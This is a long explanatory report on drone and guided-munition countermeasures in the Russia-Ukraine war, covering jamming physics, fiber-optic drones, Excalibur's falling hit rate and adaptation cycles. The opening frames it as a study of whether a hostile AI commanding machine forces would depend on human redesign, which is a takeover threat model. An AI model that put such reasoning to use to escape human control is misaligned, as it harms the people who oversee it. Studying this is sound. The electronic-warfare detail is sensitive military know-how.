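# Drone countermeasures and the human work of keeping machine forces effective

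## How drones are stopped and why the methods keep changing

Drone countermeasures are the methods armed forces use to stop drones, which are aircraft with no one aboard, controlled by a distant operator, onboard software or both. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, each side has developed new countermeasures to the other's new drones, often within weeks, and people have then had to change the drones to keep them useful. This is relevant to AI safety because in some scenarios of conflict between people and a hostile AI system, the AI controls a large force of machines. If machines at war need constant redesign by people, that might limit what the AI could do with them, unless it could do the redesign itself.

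### What a drone depends on

A typical attack drone depends on a control link, some means of navigation, a camera, a power supply and an airframe, and a defender can attack any of them.

Operators usually communicate with a drone over two radio links, which the *Survey on Intentional Interference Techniques of GNSS Signals and Radio Links* separates into one for control and one for video. Small, cheap FPV ("first-person view") drones, which operators fly using the drone's own camera, usually into a target, need both. Jamming covers a radio signal with noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Perotoni, Gaspar and Campos (2025) class jamming as a "soft kill" because the drone loses its guidance without being hit, and describe a zone around the jammer where the links stop working. One countermeasure is frequency hopping, in which the link switches rapidly among channels. Another is to replace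 radio with fiber optics. A fiber-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable in flight that carries commands and video, which jammers cannot block. The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri.

Many drones, especially long-range ones, navigate by satellite. The satellites orbit about 20,000 km up and their signals are extremely faint at the ground, so a modest transmitter nearby can jam them by drowning them out. A defender can also spoof the receiver by sending a false signal that imitates the real one, so that the drone computes a wrong position and flies off course. Defenders switch between the two methods as equipment changes. Russia has been fitting navigation antennas that resist ordinary jamming, and Kostiuk and colleagues report that this pushes its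 opponents toward spoofing.

A drone's camera is useless in thick fog unless it senses heat. In October 2025 Russian armored vehicles began to advance under fog, which hid them from the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Ukraine responded by putting thermal cameras on a significant share of its small drones. David Axe, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, credits those cameras with the collapse of the Russian advance, from a peak of about 27 square miles a day at the start of December to four at the end of the month. Other factors may also have contributed. Decoys also exploit the camera, by leading a working drone to attack a dummy.

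A small drone's battery limits its time in the air. Defenders seldom attack the battery directly, but they use up that time by forcing the crew to launch from farther back or by hiding targets so that the drone has to circle while it searches.

Guns, nets and interceptor drones (drones built to destroy other drones) can wreck a drone's airframe no matter how the operator controls it. Kostiuk and colleagues found that Ukrainian defenses were moving back toward these physical methods as jam-resistant drones spread. But a gun has a short range, a net protects only the place where it hangs, and an interceptor has to catch its target. *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) describes how Russia responded to Ukraine's interceptors with jet-powered versions of the Shahed, its Iranian-designed long-range attack drone. Protection on the target matters too. In *August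 in Ukraine* (Burke, 2026), some experts say a modern tank can take ten to twenty FPV hits before it is out of action.

### Why a nearby jammer wins, and how extra channels weaken it

A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so the power that arrives at a receiver falls steeply with distance. In open air it falls with the square of the distance, the rule that the textbook *EW 102* gives for a jammer's one-way path. Close to the ground, reflections make the loss steeper, roughly the fourth power. Whether jamming succeeds depends on the ratio of the two signals at the receiver. With similar antennas, that ratio is approximately

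J/S = (jammer power ÷ operator's power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)ⁿ

where both distances run to the receiver and n is 2 in open air and about 4 near the ground. Suppose the operator is 10 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 km from it. In open air the jammer's signal arrives a hundred times stronger, and the operator would need a hundred times the power to draw level.

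*Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, an article in the electronic-warfare journal JED, gives an example with two ground radios 3 km apart and a jammer 4 km from one of them. The jammer has slightly more power and a smaller path loss for its distance, so its signal arrives about twice as strong as the friendly one. The two signals are equally strong when the radios are about 2.5 km apart, and the message gets through at any shorter distance. This "parity distance" falls to about 1.9 km if the jammer moves in to 3 km, and rises to 3.1 km if it moves back to 5 km. In the second case, the original 3 km link works again with no change to either radio.

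A jammer has to overpower the signal at the receiver, which is on the drone for the command link and at the operator's station for the video link. As an attacking drone approaches its target, its command receiver moves away from the operator and toward any jammer on the target, so the operator's signal gets weaker relative to the jamming with every meter.

JED assumes a jammer whose signal is exactly as wide as the link it attacks. A defender who does not know which channel the drone is using has to spread the same total power over several. With ten equal channels, each gets a tenth of the power. By the formula above, the distance at which the jammer can match a given signal then falls to about a third of its previous value in open air and a little over half near the ground. With a hundred channels, it falls to a tenth in open air and a third near the ground. New frequencies therefore help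 the drone's side immediately, but only until the defender identifies them and concentrates the power again, or builds a jammer that scans first and transmits only where it detects a signal. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, both conditions for countering new frequencies were in place at the front in 2023: signals intelligence identified the drones' frequencies, and jammers had shrunk from multi-ton truck systems to devices of 1 to 30 kg.

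### The seven steps of an adaptation cycle

An adaptation cycle begins when one side fields a new weapon or defense, continues as the opponent counters it, and ends when the first side makes a change that restores its advantage. *Time Domain* (Honcharuk, 2026) lists the stages as observing the battlefield, analyzing the findings, devising solutions, producing or adapting systems, training operators and using the systems in combat. The cycle has seven steps if testing and distribution, which often cause the delays, are separated out.

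1. Notice that results have got worse. Drones fail for plenty of ordinary reasons, which makes this harder than it sounds. Burke reports that many FPV drones never reach the target or do not explode when they do, and that darkness and bad weather limit them as well. The first sign of a new jammer may be nothing more than a bad week.

2. Diagnose the cause. A lost picture could come from a jammer, a hill in the way or a faulty batch of parts. The other side has the same difficulty in reverse. JED warns that a jamming crew can report a link as disrupted when the two radios have in fact moved close enough to talk through the noise.

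3. Design a change. It can be small. Senior Lieutenant Oleksandr Vorobiov, an air-defense officer who spoke on the panel in CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* (2026), recalled that his team's first interceptor was its ordinary attack drone with a camera that could tilt upward.

4. Test it, first on a range and then against the enemy. Vorobiov's team had pilots ready before it had radar to find targets for them, so it flew ground attacks in the meantime to keep its skills.

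5. Produce the new version in numbers. One National Guard drone unit, Lasar's Group, tied itself directly to its own manufacturer, and by Honcharuk's account this cut the time from identifying a need to receiving an adapted system from months to weeks.

6. Distribute it to the whole force. Lyuba Shipovich, a software engineer who founded Dignitas, a Ukrainian nonprofit that trains soldiers and tests equipment for them, told the journalist David Kirichenko about a mobile drone-repair workshop that her side invented in early 2023. Certification took nine months, although the inventors had written the certification criteria themselves. The story appears in Open Forum's *Brains v brutality*.

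7. Retrain the people who use it. Vorobiov said that an operator who can hit small quadcopters learns to hit Shaheds without much trouble, while one trained on Shaheds needs two or three months to become a specialist in the smaller targets. Recognition software needs retraining as well. His example was a program that found Shaheds easily against open sky and then struggled when the drones came down to 50 meters and had forest behind them.

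Fast design does not make up for delays later in the cycle. A workshop may solve a problem in two days, but troops at the front may wait months for the solution because parts are scarce or nobody has trained the crews.

### Operating, repair and redesign

People operate, repair and redesign a drone force, but only redesign renews a lost advantage. Operating includes flying the drones, finding targets, loading munitions and swapping batteries. Repair returns a damaged machine to its previous condition. Redesign involves noticing a new countermeasure, finding its cause, devising and testing a change, and getting that change into the whole force.

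One way to distinguish redesign from operation and repair is to ask whether the work would still be necessary if the enemy never changed anything. Drones would still need pilots and still break, so operation and repair would go on much as before, but most redesign would stop. The case where the enemy does adapt matters more in practice, because even a perfect repair leaves a drone vulnerable to a countermeasure the enemy has already found.

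The same person can both operate drones and help redesign them. In Lasar's Group, as Honcharuk describes it, some soldiers fly, ground crews swap batteries and load munitions, technicians restore damaged drones, and analysts pool the data. Other units mix the jobs far more. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defense minister, writes that in most Ukrainian units the people who operate the drones also help modify them, and that units keep repair shops and sometimes informal research cells. He adds that much of the "intelligence" in drone warfare is still human. A pilot who switches to a spare channel before takeoff is operating the drone. A pilot who works out that the enemy now jams all the spare channels, and asks the workshop for a radio on another band, is starting a redesign. Counting job titles will therefore miss some of the redesign work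 in a force, which also affects the workforce figures discussed later.

### How long a cycle lasts

Published figures run from hours to about seven months, largely because they count different things.

| Who gives the figure | Length | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko, in The Strategist | About seven months in 2022, five or six in 2023, three to four in 2024, four to six weeks by early 2025 | How long a new battlefield technology stays in service before something replaces it |
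| Samuel Bendett, in CEPA | Two weeks to three months | Development of new drones and new defenses on both sides, as of summer 2025 |
| Kirichenko, in CEPA | Typically a few months, at times a few weeks | Adaptation and countermeasure |
| Panelists at CSIS | About four months | Changes of tactics that call for new procedures |
| Honcharuk | 6 to 24 hours, about six weeks, about six months | Quick fixes, the next batch, the next generation |

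The first row implies that the cycle became at least five times shorter in three years. Its numbers come from the same article as Shipovich's story about the repair workshop, which The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, published and Open Forum reposted. They come right after Kirichenko's interview with her and may be hers, but the article doesn't attribute them to anyone. Kirichenko's own estimate in CEPA, from mid-2025, is longer. Both estimates could be right if the four to six weeks describe the equipment that changes fastest. That would match his CEPA example of a cycle lasting only a few weeks, which was a change of radio frequencies.

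These are all estimates by practitioners and analysts, and none is backed by a count of cases. Bendett is a drone expert at CNA, an American think tank. When the CSIS moderator asked her guests for their "feeling", they broadly endorsed a figure from a former defense minister. Honcharuk was Ukraine's prime minister from 2019 to 2020 and now chairs a company that makes autonomous military systems, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that speed of change decides wars. The estimated times are all short by the standards of peacetime procurement, but they vary too much to support a single number.

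A single figure for the pace of change would be misleading because the parts of a drone change at different speeds. A crew can alter a radio setting between one night and the next. Software takes longer. Honcharuk cites an Atlantic Council report that Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks. The switch to thermal cameras took effect over a couple of months. Airframes and engines take longer still, and so do the countermeasures against them. When Russia's jet-powered drones arrived in numbers, Ukraine needed several months of 2026 to raise its interception rate against them from 50–60 percent to nearly 80 percent, according to figures from Muchitsch (2026) in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*. Claims like the one in ISDP (2026), that the war has compressed development from years into "weeks or even days", are plausible for a setting or a piece of code but much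 less so for a new aircraft.

A weapon can remain useful after the enemy finds a counter that works. In May 2026 Honcharuk wrote that a unit which updates its technology and tactics every six weeks outperforms one that updates them yearly, even with fewer people and resources. By November, Honcharuk (2026) was more careful, writing in *Winning Time* that the faster unit gains time but a slower side "can still pay in mass, as Russia does". If only one drone in ten gets through, the drone is a poor weapon for an army with a hundred of them, but an army with a hundred thousand may keep using it for a long time before redesigning it.

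## GPS-guided Excalibur shells in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers itself to a set of coordinates by satellite navigation. It relies on the same faint signals as long-range drones. In early 2023, more than half of the Excalibur shells fired by Ukrainian soldiers hit the target. By that summer, fewer than one in ten did. The soldiers could not redesign the shell themselves because only its makers and the Pentagon could change it, and Ukraine stopped using it.

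### How the shell navigates

Before firing, the crew loads the target's coordinates into the shell. In flight, the shell receives signals from at least four GPS satellites, calculates its position and moves small fins to correct its glide. It also carries an inertial measurement unit, whose sensors track the shell's motion. Nobody can jam those sensors from outside, but their small errors add up without a satellite fix to correct them. The JDAM, an American guided bomb, also combines the two methods. According to *Jamming JDAM*, an analysis for the British defense think tank RUSI, the bomb lands within 5 m of the target with GPS and within 30 m without it. A shell that lands 30 m away will often leave a gun or a vehicle intact.

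The effect of jamming also depends on where along its path the shell meets it. DOT&E's *Excalibur Family of Artillery Projectiles*, a 2003 assessment by the Pentagon's test office, describes two cases. If the jammers are near the target, the shell has already fixed its position and can finish on inertial guidance. If jamming prevents the shell from ever picking up the satellite signals, the shell never starts to steer and falls where an ordinary shell would, possibly near friendly troops.

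The open-air formula given earlier gives a jammer 30 km away an advantage of about 450,000 to one over the satellites from distance alone, and the jammer also transmits with more power. RUSI puts the GPS signal at about −127 dBm on arrival, a fifth of a trillionth of a milliwatt. It estimates that a 10-kilowatt Russian truck-mounted jammer delivers between −53 and −56 dBm at 30 km, more than ten million times as much. Encryption lets a military receiver reject a false signal that lacks the right code, but an electronic-warfare specialist told RUSI that a powerful enough jammer can still prevent the receiver from detecting the true signal. The specialist added that an enemy might also record the encrypted signal and rebroadcast it with changes.

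DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1* reports that the shell met its 10 m accuracy requirement with or without jamming in trials in Arizona in early 2014. The median miss was 3.7 m for unjammed shots at 32 km and 2.0 m for all shells. Nine years later, the Russian army's jamming was stronger than the test range's, or better placed.

### The Ukrainian study

Online.ua's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* gives the results of Ukrainian analysts' study of nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells, fired from American M777 howitzers on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. Confirmed hits fell from 55% of shells in January to 7% in July and 6% in August. At one point only one shell in 19 hit. The cost per hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. These figures are not quite consistent, because the number of shells needed per hit rose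 about ninefold while the cost per hit rose only about sixfold. Either increase would negate the shell's selling point, which was that each target would need only one.

The later figures are unreliable. The Washington Post, which obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments in 2024, reports that gunners fired far fewer shells toward the end of the study and that nobody observed where many of them landed. With so small a sample, one hit in 19 is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25%.

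### Two estimates of the half-life

Patt (2024), in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, described a much faster decline to a US House subcommittee. He said Excalibur's "efficiency rate hitting targets" was 70% when Ukraine first used it and 6% after six weeks. Patt, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, was arguing for faster software updates in the US military. He also said that a new weapon in Ukraine works at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge. A footnote credits the examples to Jack Watling, a land-warfare specialist at RUSI, but the statement doesn't give the dates, the front or the number of shells.

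The two accounts agree on where the hit rate ended up and disagree about how fast it got there. One way to compare them is by effectiveness half-life, the time in which an unchanged weapon's success rate falls by half against an adapting opponent. If the rate falls by the same proportion in each week or month, then

half-life = time elapsed ÷ log₂(starting rate ÷ final rate)

The hit rate halved about every 2.2 months in the Ukrainian study (7 months ÷ log₂(55/6)) and about every 1.7 weeks in Patt's figures (6 weeks ÷ log₂(70/6)), which is between five and six times as fast. If the manufacturer needed three months to deliver an improved shell, the study's figures imply that the old one would still be hitting about a fifth of the time when the new one arrived. Patt's figures imply that it would have been nearly useless for half of that period.

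Gaps in the August data cannot explain the difference. If the true rate that month was 12% instead of 6%, the study's half-life rises only to 3.2 months, which is even further from Patt's. Both half-lives assume a steady proportional decline, which is a rough approximation. In the study, the rate barely changed between July and August. If Excalibur worked well for two weeks before it began to fail, Patt's figures imply a half-life of little more than a week after that.

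The accounts also conflict on timing. Ukraine first fired Excalibur in 2022. If the hit rate had collapsed within six weeks of first use, it could hardly have been 55% in January 2023. The six-week figure may describe one stretch of the front after strong jammers arrived there. If jammers reached different fronts in different months, the hit rate could have collapsed quickly on each front while the overall average fell slowly, but this explanation is a guess. The study counted shells over known months, so 2.2 months is the better estimate for Excalibur as a whole.

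### Other possible causes

The Ukrainian analysts blamed GPS jamming, which was probably the main cause. But The Washington Post also reports that guided 155 mm shells from other Western countries became less effective, for unclear reasons. Some of those shells do not use GPS, so GPS jamming could not have directly misled them.

Bad target coordinates could have affected both kinds. DOT&E estimated in 2003 that a direct hit with Excalibur requires locating the target to within about 10 m. A reconnaissance drone that has lost its satellite fix may report a position with a larger error than that, so even a perfectly guided shell would miss. Russian units may also have moved more often, or dug in where they were harder to find.

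The mix of shots may also have changed. Suppose Excalibur hit 60% of the time on a lightly jammed front and 10% on a heavily jammed one throughout the year. If 90% of the shots came from the first front in January and 90% from the second in August, the overall hit rate would fall from 55% to 15% even though the rate on each front stayed the same. The crews firing Excalibur also changed. It takes more calculation and programming than an ordinary shell, and most gunners had largely given it up before American deliveries ended, so the last shots in the data came from unusual crews or went to unusual targets.

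The analysts also relied on observed hits. If they counted unobserved shots as misses, losing observation drones would by itself have lowered the recorded hit rate.

The best evidence that jamming degraded Excalibur comes from other weapons. Satellite-guided rockets fired from HIMARS launchers began missing by 50 feet (15 m) or more in the same period, and JDAM bombs improved for a time after their makers changed the guidance. But the half-life of 2.2 months reflects everything that went wrong with Excalibur, and jamming alone may have reduced its effectiveness more slowly.

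### What Ukraine could change

Ukraine could do the first two of the seven steps in an adaptation cycle, as its gunners noticed the failures and its analysts diagnosed them. Companies and officials in the United States were responsible for the third step, designing a change. A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Kyiv sent its findings to Washington and got no response, and others complained of an overly bureaucratic process. An American defense official rejected this, saying that the Pentagon and manufacturers had sometimes supplied solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples. The United States stopped sending Excalibur shells in late 2023.

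Ukrainian forces could change little beyond their tactics. They sent drones to destroy known jammers before firing HIMARS rockets, which sometimes worked. Powerful jammers are easy to find because their signals reveal their position. In January 2024 the military command asked for old M26 rockets, which have no guidance to jam and scatter bomblets over a wide area. This was a sensible way to avoid jamming, but it gave up the precision that justified the price of guided weapons.

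Patt told Congress that Ukrainian units whose own programmers can make the changes get about 50% "efficiency" from their drones, while units that depend on companies and longer supply chains struggle to reach 20%. Units with programmers probably also have better pilots and more money, so the programming may not account for the whole gap.

The US Army kept buying Excalibur, ordering another $276.5 million worth in August 2023, the month of the 6% figure, as Hoffman (2023) reported. The order is easier to understand given that American forces would expect to attack jammers from the air in a way Ukraine could not. The Army was still working on a fix for Excalibur in May 2025, according to Wilson (2025), in *U.S. Army partnerships bring critical Assured PNT capabilities to American soldiers*. U.S. Army's *Secretary of the Army visits the Army's Center of Excellence* describes the shell as under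 evaluation for upgrades based partly on data from Ukraine. Work on a separate guidance kit for ordinary shells moved faster. The Army released a version with the newer encrypted GPS signal in 2025 and planned to field one with added protection against jamming in 2026. A new long-range shell meant to stay accurate without GPS is due to enter service by fiscal 2030, according to Army Times' *General Atomics awarded US Army contract for extended-range artillery round*.

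Ukraine is still interested in guided shells. In October 2026, Militarnyi's *Ukraine May Procure Vulcano Precision-Guided Artillery Shells for Long-Range Guns* reported that Ukraine might buy Vulcano, a European 155 mm design.

### Guided bombs that did get upgrades

The JDAM is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. Ukraine first used it in February 2023. It surprised the Russians, but its success rate dropped within weeks. Some bombs missed by 65 feet (20 m) and others by about three-quarters of a mile (1.2 km). Inertial guidance should have kept them within 30 m, so the worst misses suggest a problem beyond a lost signal. The receivers may have accepted false positions, or the bombs may never have had a good fix.

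The JDAM's makers delivered improved guidance in May 2023, about three months after the bomb's first use in Ukraine. The new guidance resisted jamming better, but Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its low in July. The Washington Post reports that the rate was still above 60% for much of the year. The JDAM's hit rate had fallen, partly recovered and fallen again in the months when Excalibur's declined without recovering.

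In 2024 the US Air Force tried a different approach and ordered $23.5 million worth of seekers that would let JDAMs home in on the jammers (TWZ, *JDAM-ER Winged Bombs With Seekers That Home In On GPS Jammers*). There seem to be no published results from combat. The bomb is still in demand, and in May 2026 the US government approved the sale of 1,532 more JDAM kits to Ukraine (Jennings, 2026, *Ukraine conflict*).

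The Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb, or GLSDB, did worse, and Ukraine found it ineffective. Boeing and Saab built it by attaching a rocket motor to the GBU-39, a small bomb that aircraft normally drop. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, blamed jamming along with tactical and logistical problems for the failure of a weapon that experts took to be the GLSDB. When soldiers are fighting for their lives, he said, "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside."

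American engineers were working on an upgrade by spring 2024, and it took most of a year. The changes included stronger connections inside the bomb, which suggests that some of the trouble was mechanical. In March 2025, Reuters' *US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles* (2025) reported 19 test firings and that the bomb could return to the front within days. There seem to be no published results showing whether it then did better in combat.

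The same GBU-39, when dropped from aircraft, hit its target nearly 90% of the time in the Ukrainian assessments. The analysts credited its small surface, which makes it hard for Russian systems to detect and intercept. TWZ's *Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb Headed To Ukraine* adds that the ground-launched version flies almost twice as far, so losing GPS for part of the flight affects it more. A weapon that relies on GPS therefore need not lose half its effectiveness in two months, but Ukrainian officials still expected the weapons that worked in 2024 to become much less effective within a year.

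Unlike Excalibur, Russia's own guided bombs became more accurate despite jamming, because their makers kept changing them. The bombs use an antenna with several elements, which can block signals from a jammer's direction while still receiving satellite signals from other directions. In the textbook case, an antenna with n elements can block n − 1 directions, so adding elements forces the defender to set up more jammers in more places. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the antennas grew from four elements to eight by March 2024 and twelve by April 2025. A sixteen-element version is now in mass production.

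Journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty used satellite photographs to count bomb craters outside open fields, in places where troops are more likely to shelter, and compared the count with what random bombing would produce. Near Selydove in June 2025 there were 285 such craters against an expected 218, or 1.3 times as many. On the Huliaipole front between May and July 2026, the ratio ranged from almost 2 to 3.5. This is only a rough measure of accuracy, because the journalists do not know what the bombs were aimed at and they compared two different places. The ratio fell slightly between May and July 2026, which they think may mean that Ukrainian jamming is catching up.

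## Small attack drones in Ukraine: jamming, fiber-optic cable and nets

Drone crews can change almost any part of an FPV drone, which Ukrainian gunners could not do with the Excalibur shell. Makers assemble these drones largely from civilian components, and a unit's own technicians can fit a new radio or camera. FPV drones appeared at the front in 2023 as a substitute for scarce artillery shells, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (2026), and Ukrainian industry can now build more than 8 million a year. Each side first tried to jam the other's drones, then turned to nets and shotguns as jamming stopped working on a growing share of them.

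| Date | Move | What it defeated | What countered it | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Jammers on trucks | Store-bought quadcopters on a standard frequency | New firmware, amplifiers, better-placed antennas | Electronic-warfare troops |
| 2023 | Jammers of 1 to 30 kg | FPV drones on two common bands | More bands, frequency hopping, digital video | Jammer makers, and the intelligence staff who found the frequencies |
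| 2024–2025 | More bands, hopping, digital video | Jammers built for the old bands | Wider jamming, especially of video | Radio engineers and unit technicians |
| From March 2024 | Fiber-optic cable | All radio jamming | Trees, shotguns, nets | Spool winders and drone makers |
| From April 2025 | Nets over roads | Direct dives at vehicles | Gaps, damage, attacks on places without nets | Military construction crews and contractors |

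### More radio bands, more jammers

In 2022 the main drones to stop were Mavics, camera quadcopters made by the Chinese company DJI. Ukrainian troops used them to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 km away. Russia brought up jammers on trucks, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Ukrainian crews responded with signal amplifiers, remote antennas and extra batteries, which stretched the range to 10.5 km by autumn. The Mavic's standard frequency made it easy to jam, but within months its operators had firmware that let them switch frequencies, according to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*.

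In 2023 most FPV drones used two radio bands, at 868 and 915 MHz, so a small jammer covering both could protect a vehicle or a trench against most of them. Drone makers then moved to other bands. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports that the drones' radio links spread between 2024 and 2025 to a range from 300–400 MHz up to 1,200 MHz.

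Each new band costs the defender more than it costs the attacker. A jammer's amplifier and antenna work well over only part of the spectrum, so a jammer built for 868 and 915 MHz does little against a drone on 400 MHz. The defender can buy a separate jammer for each band or one wide jammer that spreads its power over all of them. Suppose a jammer covers 80 MHz around the two old bands, and its makers widen it to cover 300 to 1,200 MHz with the same total power. That is eleven times as much spectrum, so its reach shrinks about as much as in the earlier ten-channel example. Protecting a road then takes about two to three times as many jammers. Protecting an area takes three to eleven times as many, because the area each jammer covers shrinks with the square of its reach.

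Someone also has to place, power and protect all these jammers. Because a drone crew needs only one clear channel, the defender has to cover every band at every place a drone might strike. Molloy found that coverage along the front was still insufficient for the full range of frequencies.

Jamming also blocks friendly drones, as Meduza points out, so a unit that jams everything from 300 to 1,200 MHz grounds many of its own. And jammers remain easy to find and attack. One of Molloy's interviewees said his side often sends a single drone to find and destroy the jamming station before sending the others.

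Changing bands also causes problems for the drone's side. Lower frequencies need longer antennas, which are awkward on a small aircraft. A common type is about 8 cm long at 915 MHz and 25 cm at 300 MHz. Pilots need matching ground equipment, and any drones still in storage with the old radios become much less useful.

### Why video fails before control

By January 2026, an FPV drone's control link resisted jamming better than its video link. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* describes a visit that month to the workshop of a Ukrainian strike unit. The unit's control radios held up well, switching channels automatically and showing the pilot when they were being jammed. Russian jammers on high ground well behind the front scan for the video signal and drown it out, filling the pilot's screen with static.

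This is partly because steering commands contain far less data than moving pictures, so a control radio can repeat them or send them slowly enough to get through noise. The receiver's position also matters. The video receiver is with the pilot, so the picture signal weakens as the drone flies away, while a jammer on a hill stays at the same distance from the pilot. If the drone goes from 5 km to 10 km out, its picture signal arrives with a quarter of the power in open air and a sixteenth near the ground. The picture is therefore most likely to fail just before impact.

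Soldiers could also intercept analog video by tuning a portable receiver to the right frequency, which let them see what the drone was about to hit. Digital video with frequency hopping is much harder to intercept, but it costs more and delays the picture. Schwennesen compares delays of 20 and 100 milliseconds. At 60 km/h, a drone travels a third of a meter during the shorter delay and 1.7 m during the longer one, and 1.7 m is enough to miss a hatch or a running soldier.

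Most front-line crews have therefore kept analog video and moved it to unusual frequencies, including some where satellite traffic helps hide it. In the workshop Schwennesen visited, the unit's engineers worked with private suppliers on this change.

Crews can also shorten the radio path. An interviewee quoted in Isegoria's blog post *It really depends on how skillful the pilot is* describes fixed-wing drones that carry an FPV drone 30 to 50 km, release it and relay its signals, which gets past most jammers at the front. Molloy reports that some drones use Ukrainian SIM cards and fly over the mobile network. A defender could stop those drones by shutting down the network, but that would also cut off everyone else who depends on it.

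### How often the drones hit

Published success rates for FPV drones range from 10% to 80%, largely because they count different things. One of the clearest counts comes from a writer in War on the Rocks who kept statistics while working with a drone team in Ukraine. Of the team's flights, 43% hit the intended target and exploded properly. That figure excludes requests from headquarters that the team declined because of weather, technical faults or jamming. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to between 20 and 30%, which implies that the team declined between 30% and just over half of all requests.

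The other figures roughly fit this one. Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces* gives 20 to 40% for both armies. The interviewee in the Isegoria post put the best pilots at 70 to 80% and mid-level ones at 40 to 50%, so an army's average depends heavily on how many new pilots it has.

Jamming explains only some of the failures, because fiber-optic drones, which cannot be jammed, also fail. In UAS Vision's *Accuracy Comparison of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones*, Oleksii Babenko, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, said that Ukrainian fiber-optic drones reached their targets 10 to 30% of the time at distances of up to 15 km, and up to 50% of the time with 10 km spools. The low end of that range, nine failures in ten, is the worst rate in any of these accounts. Babenko put the Russian rate at 80% for flights of up to 20 km, but this figure came from intercepted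 radio traffic, which is a weak basis for a percentage.

None of these sources follows one unchanged design over time, so they can't provide a half-life like Excalibur's. The closest evidence is in the Ukrinform article, where Robert Brovdi, who commanded the drone regiment Madiar's Birds, complained about some drones from early in the war. He said they had lost their effectiveness or become outdated, but the state kept buying them and pilots kept receiving them, while the list of targets hit did not grow. Molloy puts Ukraine's consumption at more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, up from about 10,000 in 2024, and at that scale a poor design can go unnoticed for a long time.

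### A week to copy, years to produce

On 7 March 2024 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, documented Russian FPV drones controlled by fiber-optic cable. The drones were immune to jamming and gave off no radio signal to detect. Ukrainians copied the design a week later, according to Molloy.

Armies have steered missiles by wire for decades, and one of Molloy's interviewees, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that the company had built a fiber-optic drone in 2022. The obstacle was the price of the cable, which was $1,000 per 500 m, or $20,000 for 10 km. Molloy gives the same price for a large cargo drone that can make several trips in a night, whereas an FPV drone uses up its cable in one flight. The maker spoke anonymously and has an interest in claiming to have been first, but Kostiuk and colleagues also date Ukraine's experiments to 2022 and report that the country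 struggled to expand production.

Ukraine took a week to copy the fiber-optic design in March 2024. Russia reportedly increased its production from November 2024. In January 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that the two armies used roughly the same number of drones but that Ukraine was still "catching up" in fiber-optic ones.

Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) explains why Ukrainian companies needed time to produce fiber-optic drones. These drones are in one way simpler than radio drones, since they need no antennas or video transmitter, but their spools are hard to make. The fiber lacks the protective coating of an ordinary internet cable, and a kink, an uneven layer or too much tension during winding can ruin it. Russia mostly bought spools already wound in China and adapted its drones to fit them. Ukrainian companies had to learn to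 wind their own, usually on homemade machines that they recalibrated for each new drone model. Even a momentary power cut could spoil a whole batch.

The fiber-optic spool weighs more than a kilogram and shifts the drone's center of gravity, so makers had to rebalance weight, thrust and power consumption. Some companies made only drones and others only spools, and for a time units received the parts separately. "We glued, soldered and improvised," said Ihor Raikov, who runs unmanned systems for a National Guard brigade, and many of the drones still crashed for no obvious reason. Another crew's vehicle made three or four trips under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

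Ukraine's former defense minister said the armed forces had received 352,000 fiber-optic drones since July 2025, or close to 60,000 a month. The maker of one Russian model, the Knyaz Vandal, claims to build up to 50,000 a month. Raikov estimated direct state supply met only about a third of his side's demand. Units bought the rest on online marketplaces, using their own budgets or soldiers' own money.

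Estimates of the share of drones that use fiber-optic cable differ. A Ukrainian officer told Ukrainska Pravda in January 2026 that it was no more than 15% along the whole front. In April, StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) gave 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia, which is hard to reconcile with Syrskyi's statement that Ukraine was behind. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reported that the share in Ukraine's National Guard had risen from about a fifth to 70% by September. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so its figure cannot be compared directly with the January estimate for the whole front.

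### Range, weight and snagging

The range of fiber-optic drones grew quickly. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025), Russian fiber-optic drones could strike about 7 km deep in early spring 2025 and about 20 km deep that summer. By January 2026, typical ranges on both sides were 15 to 25 km. Molloy reports later cases of 40 to 50 km, and up to 65 km for Russia.

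Russian soldiers wind some spools themselves. One soldier who specializes in this work said in September on Zvezda, the Russian Defense Ministry's television channel, that a 10 km spool was a serious achievement when he started and that the figure is now 50 km (*Дроновод сообщил об увеличении дальности оптоволоконных БПЛА в пять раз*, 2026). Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, reports that a Chinese company was selling spools of up to 100 km in Russia in November. A drone with a 100 km spool would strike less than 100 km into enemy territory, because the crew launches from behind its own lines and every detour uses up cable.

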